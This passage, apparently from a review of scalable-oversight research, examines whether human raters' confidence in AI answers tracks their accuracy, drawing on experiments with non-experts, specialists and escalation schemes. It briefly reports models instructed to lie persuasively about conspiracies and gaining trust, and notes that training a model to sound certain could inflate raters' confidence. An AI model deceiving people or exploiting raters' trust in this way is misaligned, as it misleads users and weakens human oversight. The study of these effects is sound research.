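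Fluency may also discourage checks that readers could easily do. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes metacognitive laziness, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices. Knowing the subject doesn't always help. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even though they know Noah built it. The Conversation calls this the Moses illusion and adds that people often later use the false information they failed to notice. A biochemist might similarly miss a wrong enzyme in a fluent sentence, even if they could have named the right one.

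### Confidence in the AI, in the answer and in oneself

Researchers who study reactions to AI answers ask about three things, and often call all of them confidence or trust. Confidence in the AI is how reliable a person thinks the system is in general. Confidence in the answer is how likely they think a particular answer is to be right. Confidence in their own judgment is how well they think they can tell good answers from bad.

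For a single verdict, confidence in the answer also determines how sure the rater should be of the verdict. Let q be the probability that a rater gives to the answer being right. If they choose the likelier verdict, then:

Confidence in the verdict = the larger of q and 1 − q

A biochemist who gives an answer an 80% chance of being right should approve it with 80% confidence, and one who gives it 30% should reject it with 70% confidence.

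A rater can give well-calibrated confidence ratings without judging any answers. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of pharmacology questions right, and a biochemist who knows this approves every answer with 90% confidence without reading it. The biochemist is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors, and a company that already knows the system's record learns nothing from the ratings. This does little harm if the biochemist admits to having added nothing. But a biochemist who read the answers and found them convincing could give the same ratings and believe they were based on their own expertise.

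### Wrong advice about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. They had chosen details that people rarely write about online, and the model's answers were wrong almost every time.

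In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies used stored wrong answers. Participants chose whether to see the advice, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
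| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

News coverage such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) combined three results from different groups of people. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% among the unpaid participants pooled from Studies 2 to 4, and confidence rose from about 30% to 76% among the unpaid participants in Study 2, the only study that asked about confidence.

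In Study 2, people without AI declined to answer much less often than in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged participants to guess. If so, adding a confidence scale to a company's rating form might lead raters to skip fewer questions they can't judge, though a difference between separate experiments is weak evidence for this.

Participants rated how sure they were of their own answers, from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% right, so they were hardly overconfident if we read the ratings as percentages. Those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. They had asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so many of their answers were presumably the model's, and their ratings mix confidence in the AI with confidence in themselves. The AI group also attempted more questions but got fewer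 right, so the advice must have led some of them to drop answers they would otherwise have got right.

Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. When advice was optional, they asked for it less often than unpaid participants did, and in the AI groups they got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, paid participants with AI also declined more often, but still on only 7% or 8% of questions. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three studies supported this. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents each over six questions, compared with 8 cents for those without it.

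Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their standard for how much they need to know before answering when a fluent reply is available. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that participants answered because they thought they were probably right. Under this payment rule, people should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong, and paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average. People without AI didn't follow the rule closely, though, since they attempted most questions when paid despite averaging 37.7% confidence. If the simpler explanation is right, telling raters to speak up when they are unsure won't help much, because a convincing wrong answer leaves them feeling sure.

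The experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure the advice was wrong. People who adopt an AI system's answers will be right as often as it is. The unpaid AI group's confidence would have been about right on average if the system had been right 76% of the time, and too low if it had been right 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six film questions right, although every newer model the researchers tried failed the hardest one. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually good reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

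Film trivia also gives people very little to reason with. They either remember the colour of a uniform or they don't, whereas a biochemist can check at least part of a pharmacology answer against what they know. These participants were also answering questions with AI help, rather than rating AI answers as participants do in experiments designed to study oversight.

### What models know and what readers think they know

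Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in AI answers. They showed 301 Prolific participants questions that an AI model had answered, along with its explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

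The researchers also measured each model's confidence. For the exam questions, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the four options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities.

The models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 for both sets of exam answers and 0.78 for trivia, where 0.5 is chance. For the readers' confidence, the area was between 0.59 and 0.60. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

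Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. Some of this may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

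In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version of about nine words gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but their resolution did not improve. The average area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version with no explanation.

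These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to use the extra detail. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the same option as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A longer explanation could help someone who knows the subject, because it contains more claims to test. Three more sentences about folates might help the biochemist judge the chemistry while falsely reassuring them about the dose.

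One exam question shows how a model's explanation can change while its answer stays the same. A moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the model has to identify what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The correct answer is their velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it answered correctly but added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When they told it to sound sure, it argued for the same answer without any such doubt. A reader who judged the answer by its explanation would therefore have been influenced by the researchers' instructions.

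### Self-assessment after working with AI

People who solve problems with AI can also misjudge how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues tested this in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, which Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes as the most direct evidence available. In two preregistered studies, 246 and 452 participants worked on logic problems like those in law-school admission tests. In the first, people using AI scored about three points above the normal level for the test but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

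Overestimating by four points doesn't alone show that AI made people overconfident, since Kruger and Dunning's students also overestimated their scores on a logic test without any AI. People also produced the score together with the AI, so they could have overestimated it by trusting the AI too much or by thinking too highly of their own reasoning. The overestimate therefore doesn't measure only their confidence in their own judging.

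The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern shrank or disappeared among people using AI, who overestimated themselves by similar amounts whatever their score. Koch considers this the most important finding and argues that AI separates the quality of people's work from their understanding of it. The pattern may also have shrunk because AI brought scores closer together, which would narrow the gap in overestimation between the bottom and top quarters even if nobody's insight into their own performance had changed. If self-estimates are unrelated to scores, for example, a ten-point gap in scores produces a ten-point gap in overestimation, and a four-point gap in scores produces a four-point gap in overestimation.

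Renstrom (2026) reports that participants with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance and judged it less accurately. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. If users ask again, the answer may change, which would give them a reason for doubt that one polished answer doesn't provide.

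A larger experiment found no clear effect of AI on self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) assigned 704 people to five groups, one without AI, and compared their predicted and actual scores on a six-question final test. Every group scored higher than it had predicted, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that used AI with no added feedback or rewards. The differences across the five groups were not significant. The difference between those two groups alone is about twice its standard error, so AI may have had a small effect. But with ten possible pairs of groups, one difference of that size could easily be chance.

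The experiment also found no significant difference in resolution, with average areas of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. But the researchers had to leave out 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong, and with so few questions per person, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experiment is still a useful contrast to the work of Fernandes and colleagues, because it had a control group and found that people underestimated themselves.

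The clearest evidence that AI can affect people's confidence in their own judgement comes from another experiment Koch describes, in which Li and colleagues randomly varied how confident an AI system sounded. Participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's. The effect continued after they stopped working with the AI, and feedback only partly reduced it. A rater who becomes more confident while reading one batch of assertive answers could therefore stay more confident while judging the next. Koch also suggests that long, fluent explanations make people rate their own understanding more highly. That is plausible, but the ratings that rose with length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it, because participants were rating the AI's answers, not their own understanding.

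### Trust in the system

People can come to trust an AI system more because it has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against.

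These models were following instructions to persuade, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model misleads people without being told to. Encouragingly, later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But trust ratings were higher for the misleading conversations, which is a problem for anyone who uses readers' trust as a sign of quality.

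Friendliness may have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The conversational style weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition. Being able to verify the information made people more sceptical, but only about half used the fact check, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper article on what appears to be the same study of 477 adults.

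How credible an AI answer seems may depend more on the reader than on the text. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Responses richer in content seemed more credible, but differences between people explained most of the variation. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, or had used ChatGPT before, found the information more credible. These are correlations, so they don't show that familiarity with ChatGPT causes trust. The differences between people are still a reason to compare the same rater's confidence across differently worded answers, since two raters may differ for reasons unrelated to wording.

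Confidence in an AI system and confidence in oneself can also have opposite effects. Koch cites a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who used AI at work, in which those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. In an experiment by He and colleagues with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A biochemist who trusts the AI too much will approve bad answers, while an overconfident one may reject good answers. Overseers can't tell which problem they have by asking themselves only how confident they are.

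### Wording and warnings that helped

AI text can also make readers' confidence more accurate. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose strongly from each phrase to the next. To simulate a system whose wording reflects its confidence, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's own confidence. Readers' confidence in those cases was better calibrated and had better resolution.

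Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the correct one. That would seriously limit someone working alone, but a rater who can escalate only needs to recognise doubtful answers and pass them on. An honest "I am not sure about the dose" would have been enough to send the biochemist to the drug's label.

The method depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its mistakes. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on the exam questions, and a wrong answer given with high confidence would come with "I am sure". Readers believed the phrase whether the answer was right or wrong, so a developer could raise their confidence by training a model to sound certain, without making its answers more accurate. Explanations have a similar limit. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved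 people's metacognition when they made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. Some displays designed to reduce over-reliance use the same principle.

Even a general warning may help readers spot fabrications. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of AI-written texts that were genuine or contained minor or major fabrications. People warned that AI can make things up rated both kinds of fabricated text lower, but did not rate the genuine texts significantly lower. This is surprising because the warning didn't identify the false texts. They may have noticed something odd and taken it more seriously once they had a reason to. Fischhoff and Slovic's warning did much less for people judging children's drawings, who had almost no useful clues. A warning may therefore help only readers who know enough to notice something odd.

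## Experiments with non-experts checking AI answers

Researchers have tested whether non-experts are better at reaching the right verdict on an AI answer when they can question the model, ask it to argue the other side or look things up. Several also asked participants how sure they were.

### People and a model together

Bowman and colleagues tried the sandwiching design in 2022 with a deliberately simple method, in which people chatted with a model and then answered multiple-choice questions. Half the questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other half came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. In each half, four people answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

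| | Exam questions: right | Exam questions: confidence | Story questions: right | Story questions: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 54% | 49% | 38% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | – | 59% | – |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 66% | – | 67% | – |
| People with the model | 75% | 80% | 77% | 75% |

People did better with the model and also became much more confident. The added confidence was justified on the story questions, but on the exam questions people went from 3 points underconfident to 5 points overconfident. Calibration error, here the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five confidence levels, fell from 17 to 7 points on the story questions and rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. One possible reason is that people could check the model's claims about a story by searching the text, and often asked it for quotations to search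 for, but had nothing to check its claims against on the exam questions.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers to each question by multiplying their probabilities, which gives more weight to confident answers. If four people are each 80% sure of the same option, their combined confidence comes out above 99.9%, before a cap of 99% is applied. This method assumes the four worked independently, but they had all consulted the same model. The combined answer reached the 99% cap on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and only 81% of those answers were right. The group got 22 questions wrong in total, including about 16 on which its confidence was 99%. An overseer who sent the 16 less certain questions to a specialist would have caught only about six of the mistakes.

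Participants also learned the right answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that people could find out which ways of questioning the model worked, but they acknowledge that it removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is recognising that a method is reliable without being told.

### Answering when they knew and deferring when they didn't

Recchia and colleagues reviewed the conversations from this experiment, and from a repeat of it with a stronger model, to see how people had managed to beat the model. On the exam questions in the original experiment, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, according to the shorter version of their paper, published through the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Recchia and colleagues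 suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The story questions showed no such pattern, as one would expect, since nobody could know the answers beforehand.

The message counts are weak evidence for this by themselves. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and to more mistakes, whatever people do with the model's replies. And four or five messages per question is a lot for someone who is just deferring. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole result. Suppose that people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Then:

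Accuracy alone = k + (1 − k)/4 = 57%, which makes k about 43%

Accuracy with the model = k + (1 − k) × (the model's accuracy) = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = about 76%

The participants actually scored 75%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that nobody has partial knowledge and that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. Still, the calculation shows that people could have beaten the model by 18 points without spotting any false claims.

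The strategy requires good metacognition, since people have to recognise which answers they know. These participants seemed able to do so, as their confidence without the model was fairly well calibrated. The strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can, which is when oversight is most needed.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people could not answer from memory. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions. One was about contract law, one about the law of evidence and one about surgery. The fourth asked which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone with professional experience of law or medicine, but opened the study to any suitable Prolific user in the UK because so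 many people dropped out. Most participants were presumably still non-experts.

Participants chatted with GPT-3.5. (One passage in the longer version of the paper names GPT-4, but its methods section and the AAAI version both give GPT-3.5.) The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each person four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, and asked them not to look anything up. People spent about seven minutes on each question.

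Before the conversation, participants got 55% right, where guessing would give 50%. They also rated their confidence on a five-step scale from "I'm just guessing" to "I'm certain". On questions where they rated their confidence above "I'm just guessing", they got only 60% right. Keeping their own answers to those questions would have been much less accurate than deferring to the model, which may be why the strategy from the earlier experiment didn't help here.

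After the conversation, participants got 71% right, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's original answers. They typically gave those answers an 81% chance of being right, up from 53%, so they trusted the model slightly more than its accuracy justified.

The average combines some corrected errors with a larger number of right answers lost. Each participant had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and participants got 72 of these 192 cases right. The overall figure implies that they went wrong about 100 times on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

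The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone had avoided the model's mistake. Only one person reported having already known the answer. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation after getting it wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. It is encouraging that people can sometimes detect a mistake in a subject they know nothing about, but this method depends on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

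### Arguments for both sides

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Reading the arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer and shifted by the average amount would end up 83% confident without the arguments and 74% confident with them.

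Participants who had read the arguments did better than those who had not on the questions where the model was wrong. Across all questions, they got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but the test for an overall benefit was not significant. Their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329).

Scores this high make sense only on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, a person who read nothing and always gave the model's answer a 75% probability would score 0.375. The probabilities from the group that read the arguments were therefore about as useful as always answering 75%, and the other group's were a little better.

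The group with the arguments did better on the model's mistakes but had the worse score. Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without the arguments was more confident in the model, which was usually right. The Brier score weights all questions equally, so trusting a model that is right three times out of four improves the score. An overseer for whom approving a wrong answer is much worse than doubting a right one might well prefer the group with the worse score.

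The researchers also told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no detectable difference. The bonus depended on whether an AI system that imitated a participant's questioning became more accurate, not on the participant's own answers, so the result doesn't show whether paying people for correct answers would help.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

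The second study gave people much more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The questions covered the same subjects as before, but the Lojban ones now asked which of two translations was better. Specialists had helped write the questions and had verified the answers. Each question came with an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48.

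Participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They set it when they first read the question, again after reading GPT-4's answer, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they were not allowed to use AI tools. Half also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

This research barely changed the number of right verdicts. Participants ended with 74% right without a list and 73% with one. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's output.

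Reading GPT-4's answers had already made participants more confident in them, and the research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some sense of the difference. But it rose for wrong answers in both groups, and also among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

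Participants' accounts suggest that this happened because many of them treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One person, who had found nothing that disputed GPT-4's wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

It is sensible to become a little surer after a search that turns up no problem. How much surer depends on how likely the search was to reveal a problem if there was one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a proportion d of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing wrong:

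Probability that the answer is right = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, confidence should rise from 75% to 94%. If it would expose only 20%, confidence should rise to just 79%. In that second case, confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average, from 75% to 63%, because the searcher will discover one in five of them and drop them completely. A person who weighs evidence correctly can become surer of a particular wrong answer, but shouldn't usually become surer of wrong answers as a group. Recchia and colleagues' participants did, which suggests that they overrated what their searches could find. (There were only 12 wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading ones could have affected this result.)

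The lists of questions may have contributed. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth, according to Recchia and colleagues. Someone could work through most of a list, find that everything agreed with GPT-4, and never check the part that was wrong. The researchers suspect that finding support for any of the surrounding claims made people more confident in the final answer. A biochemist could do the same with the methotrexate answer by looking up the enzyme, the folates and folinic acid, finding all three sentences correct, and becoming more confident in the dose without having checked it.

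Ten more people answered the same questions by web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group, compared with 4 among the people who saw GPT-4's answers without the lists. If verdicts were independent and each had a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions. The lower figure of 4 means that people were largely right and wrong on the same questions. Having several such raters check the same answer would therefore protect a company much less than the number of raters suggests. However, the group of ten was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

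Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on questions with two options, and they say their results show little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They also expect that the bias might be weaker in judges who know the subject.

### Specialists judging research ideas

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested people who did know the subject, in this case management research. They recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals and 174 junior researchers. They reduced 120 recently published papers to short pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. Participants placed each pitch in one of four quality tiers, and a rating counted as right if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the paper. After each rating,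 participants reported how confident they were and how familiar with the topic, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts got 36% right on average and the juniors 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Their confidence was almost no guide to which ratings were right:

| | Experts | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
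| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.056 | 0.095 |

The juniors' correlation is statistically significant and the experts' is not, mostly because the juniors gave more ratings. The experts' correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so they may have been no worse than the juniors at knowing when they were right. Both correlations are tiny in practical terms, corresponding to a type-2 area of roughly 0.53 for the experts and 0.56 for the juniors, where 0.5 means that confidence is useless.

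Among the experts, familiarity with the topic also had almost no correlation with being right (0.013). This is relevant because an editor who works on leadership and rates a pitch about supply chains is a little like a rater from a neighbouring field. The published figures don't show whether familiarity made the editors more confident, but Gong and colleagues have released the ratings, so anyone could check.

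There are good reasons not to conclude that specialists in general lack self-knowledge. The experts' accuracy was not far above chance, which by itself keeps resolution low. Journal tier was also a debatable standard, because a good idea can end up in a modest journal if the study was badly done, and the participants saw nothing of how the studies were done. The experts hardly agreed beyond chance about which tier a pitch belonged in. The correlations also pool everyone's ratings, so if some people habitually choose 4 and others 2, those habits could hide a relationship that exists within each person.

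The experiment also didn't involve AI work, because the pitches came from journal papers. It is most relevant to AI output that has no agreed right answer, such as a research proposal. For such work, a specialist's stated confidence may add very little information to their verdict.

### Errors planted in an AI system's reviews

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether people notice when an AI system's judgement is wrong. The system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve raters from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

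The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the system could be wrong and to verify its scores instead of copying them, but did not tell them about the planted errors. The analysis covers 26 of these errors, of which 9 made a video look better than it was and 17 made it look worse.

Raters disagreed (an agreement rating of 1 or 2) with the altered scores 44% of the time and with sound scores 10% of the time. The disagreement rate rose from 29% for scores that were two points off to 55% for those four points off. Raters also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

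If 10% of an AI system's scores were wrong and a rater performed at these rates, about 6% of the scores the rater accepted would be wrong. The check would help, but the rater would accept more than half of the wrong scores.

Raters seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases when EduPanel's score contained a planted error and in 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad AI judgement without acting on it. But each rater had already scored the video before seeing EduPanel's score. If the rater's score was reasonable, leaving it alone was the right response to a planted error. So the low rate of revision is not a failure of oversight, and it may even have protected the ratings. The missed errors are more worrying, because a rater who is asked only to approve or reject an AI judgement has no earlier score of their own to rely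 on.

A biology video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an error that nobody had planted. The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of division, but it is copied before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, while EduPanel flagged the mistake. One rater had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the point, but their score looked the same as everyone else's. The experiment can't show whether the other 11 were equally unsure or quite confident, because the raters gave no confidence ratings, only levels of agreement with EduPanel.

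This example also shows why the 44% may be too optimistic for specialist work. Dong and colleagues removed any planted error that a person could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. That was fair to the raters, but it excluded the errors that someone from another field is most likely to miss, such as the one about meiosis or a daily dose of methotrexate.

### The missing experiment

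None of these researchers asked people from a neighbouring field how sure they were of each verdict on an AI answer and then compared those verdicts with specialists' judgements. A brief search of papers posted since mid-2025 found no study that did. A suitable experiment may still exist, because the search did not cover older work or look separately at law, medicine, code and mathematics.

Recchia and colleagues' second study comes closest to testing whether non-experts can tell how well they judge AI answers in specialist domains. It includes AI answers, a probability for every verdict and correct answers verified by specialists. Of the 116 participants, including the ten who worked without GPT-4, 16 reported professional experience or higher-level study in medicine and 10 in law. Neither background had a significant effect on the probability that participants gave to the right answer.

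That result doesn't show that training is useless, because the analysis looked for an effect of medical experience across all the questions, including those on contract law and Lojban. If experience helped only with surgery, and surgery made up a quarter of the questions, the average would show only a quarter of the benefit. The researchers also did not ask which branch of medicine people knew. A surgeon would be a specialist on the surgery questions, while a pharmacist or a medical student might be closer to a neighbouring-field rater. The researchers have published their data, and if it includes people's answers about their experience, somebody could compare confidence on the surgery questions alone. With at most 16 people, and probably only a few wrong AI answers about surgery, that comparison could detect only a large difference.

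In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared how different AI systems answered real clinical questions. According to the paper, physicians are hard to recruit for this work, and researchers commonly use language models as judges instead. When the researchers gave such models the same comparisons, the models' judgments generally matched the specialists' on which system was best but showed more extreme differences between answers. The researchers could also have given biochemists the same pairs of answers and asked how sure they were of each choice, to learn how their judgments compare with the specialists'.

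*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows how non-specialists can judge AI answers well under easier conditions. Two of its authors marked answers to questions about statutes, with the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them. They consider their marking reliable even without specialised legal expertise, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But a rater with an official answer only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, so the study can't show whether the raters would have recognised their own mistakes without the official answers.

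Placing the biochemist somewhere between the lay raters who checked legal answers and the editors who judged research ideas would be an unsafe way to fill the gap, because the two groups did different tasks and their results were scored by very different standards. Partial knowledge could also help a rater notice some errors while making others more convincing.

The calculation about searches makes clearer what good self-knowledge would look like here. Suppose each claim in a pharmacology answer has a 75% chance of being right, and the biochemist would notice 80% of mistakes about enzymes but only 5% of mistakes about doses. If nothing seems wrong, they should be 94% sure of a claim about an enzyme and 76% sure of a claim about a dose. An experimenter could test whether biochemists make this distinction by asking how confident they are in each claim.

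## What goes wrong when oversight relies on raters' confidence

Suppose a biochemist is 94% sure of a claim about an enzyme and 76% sure of a claim about a dose. Based on those figures, a company could let the biochemist skip the dose claim, pass it to a specialist, or use an AI system's verdict on it instead. It could also give the biochemist's verdict on the enzyme more weight than another person's, or tell customers how many mistakes to expect. Some of these uses need calibration, some need resolution and some need both, so a rater who is suitable for one use may be useless for another.

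### Escalating and abstaining

Escalating a fixed number of verdicts needs only resolution. The invented biochemists A and B were each right on 65 of 100 verdicts, 50 given at 90% confidence and 50 at 70%. Suppose a specialist who is always right has time to check 50 of each rater's verdicts:

| Verdicts that the specialist checks | Mistakes found | Right after the check |
|---|---|---|
| A's 50 least confident | 18 | 83 |
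| B's 50 least confident | 30 | 95 |
| 50 at random, from either rater | 17.5 on average | 82.5 on average |

A's confidence beats picking at random by half a verdict.

If an overseer corrects A's confidence by replacing every "90%" with "66%" and every "70%" with "64%", the bias disappears. But the same 50 verdicts still have the lowest confidence, so the specialist finds the same 18 mistakes.

Calibration matters when raters escalate everything below a set level of confidence. Suppose a wrong verdict costs five times as much as a specialist's check, so a verdict is worth accepting unchecked only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the company takes A's confidence at face value, it accepts A's 90% verdicts and pays for 50 checks and 17 mistakes, a total equal to the cost of 135 checks. After the correction, none of A's verdicts pass the threshold, so the company saves money by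 no longer relying on A and paying for 100 checks. B costs the equivalent of 75 checks with or without a correction.

The overseer may not find out which kind of rater they have, because nobody checks the verdicts that raters keep. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a remedy for a similar arrangement, where a cheap auditor flags suspicious answers for an expensive judge. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, so it can find mistakes even if the auditor never flags anything. If a specialist checked ten randomly chosen confident verdicts from each biochemist, they would find, on average, three or four mistakes in A's and one in B's. Ten verdicts could easily mislead, but the difference would be clear after several batches.

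Two raters with the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of supervision. To get 90 of the 100 verdicts right, the specialist would have to check about 42 of B's but about 71 of A's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a real comparison between two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

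Abstaining works like escalating, except that nobody else judges the skipped items. If both biochemists skip the items on which they are 70% sure, B's remaining verdicts are 90% right and A's are 66% right. A's employer loses half the labels for an accuracy gain of one percentage point. Raters who decide for themselves when to skip also need to be well calibrated, because overconfident raters will rarely feel unsure enough to skip.

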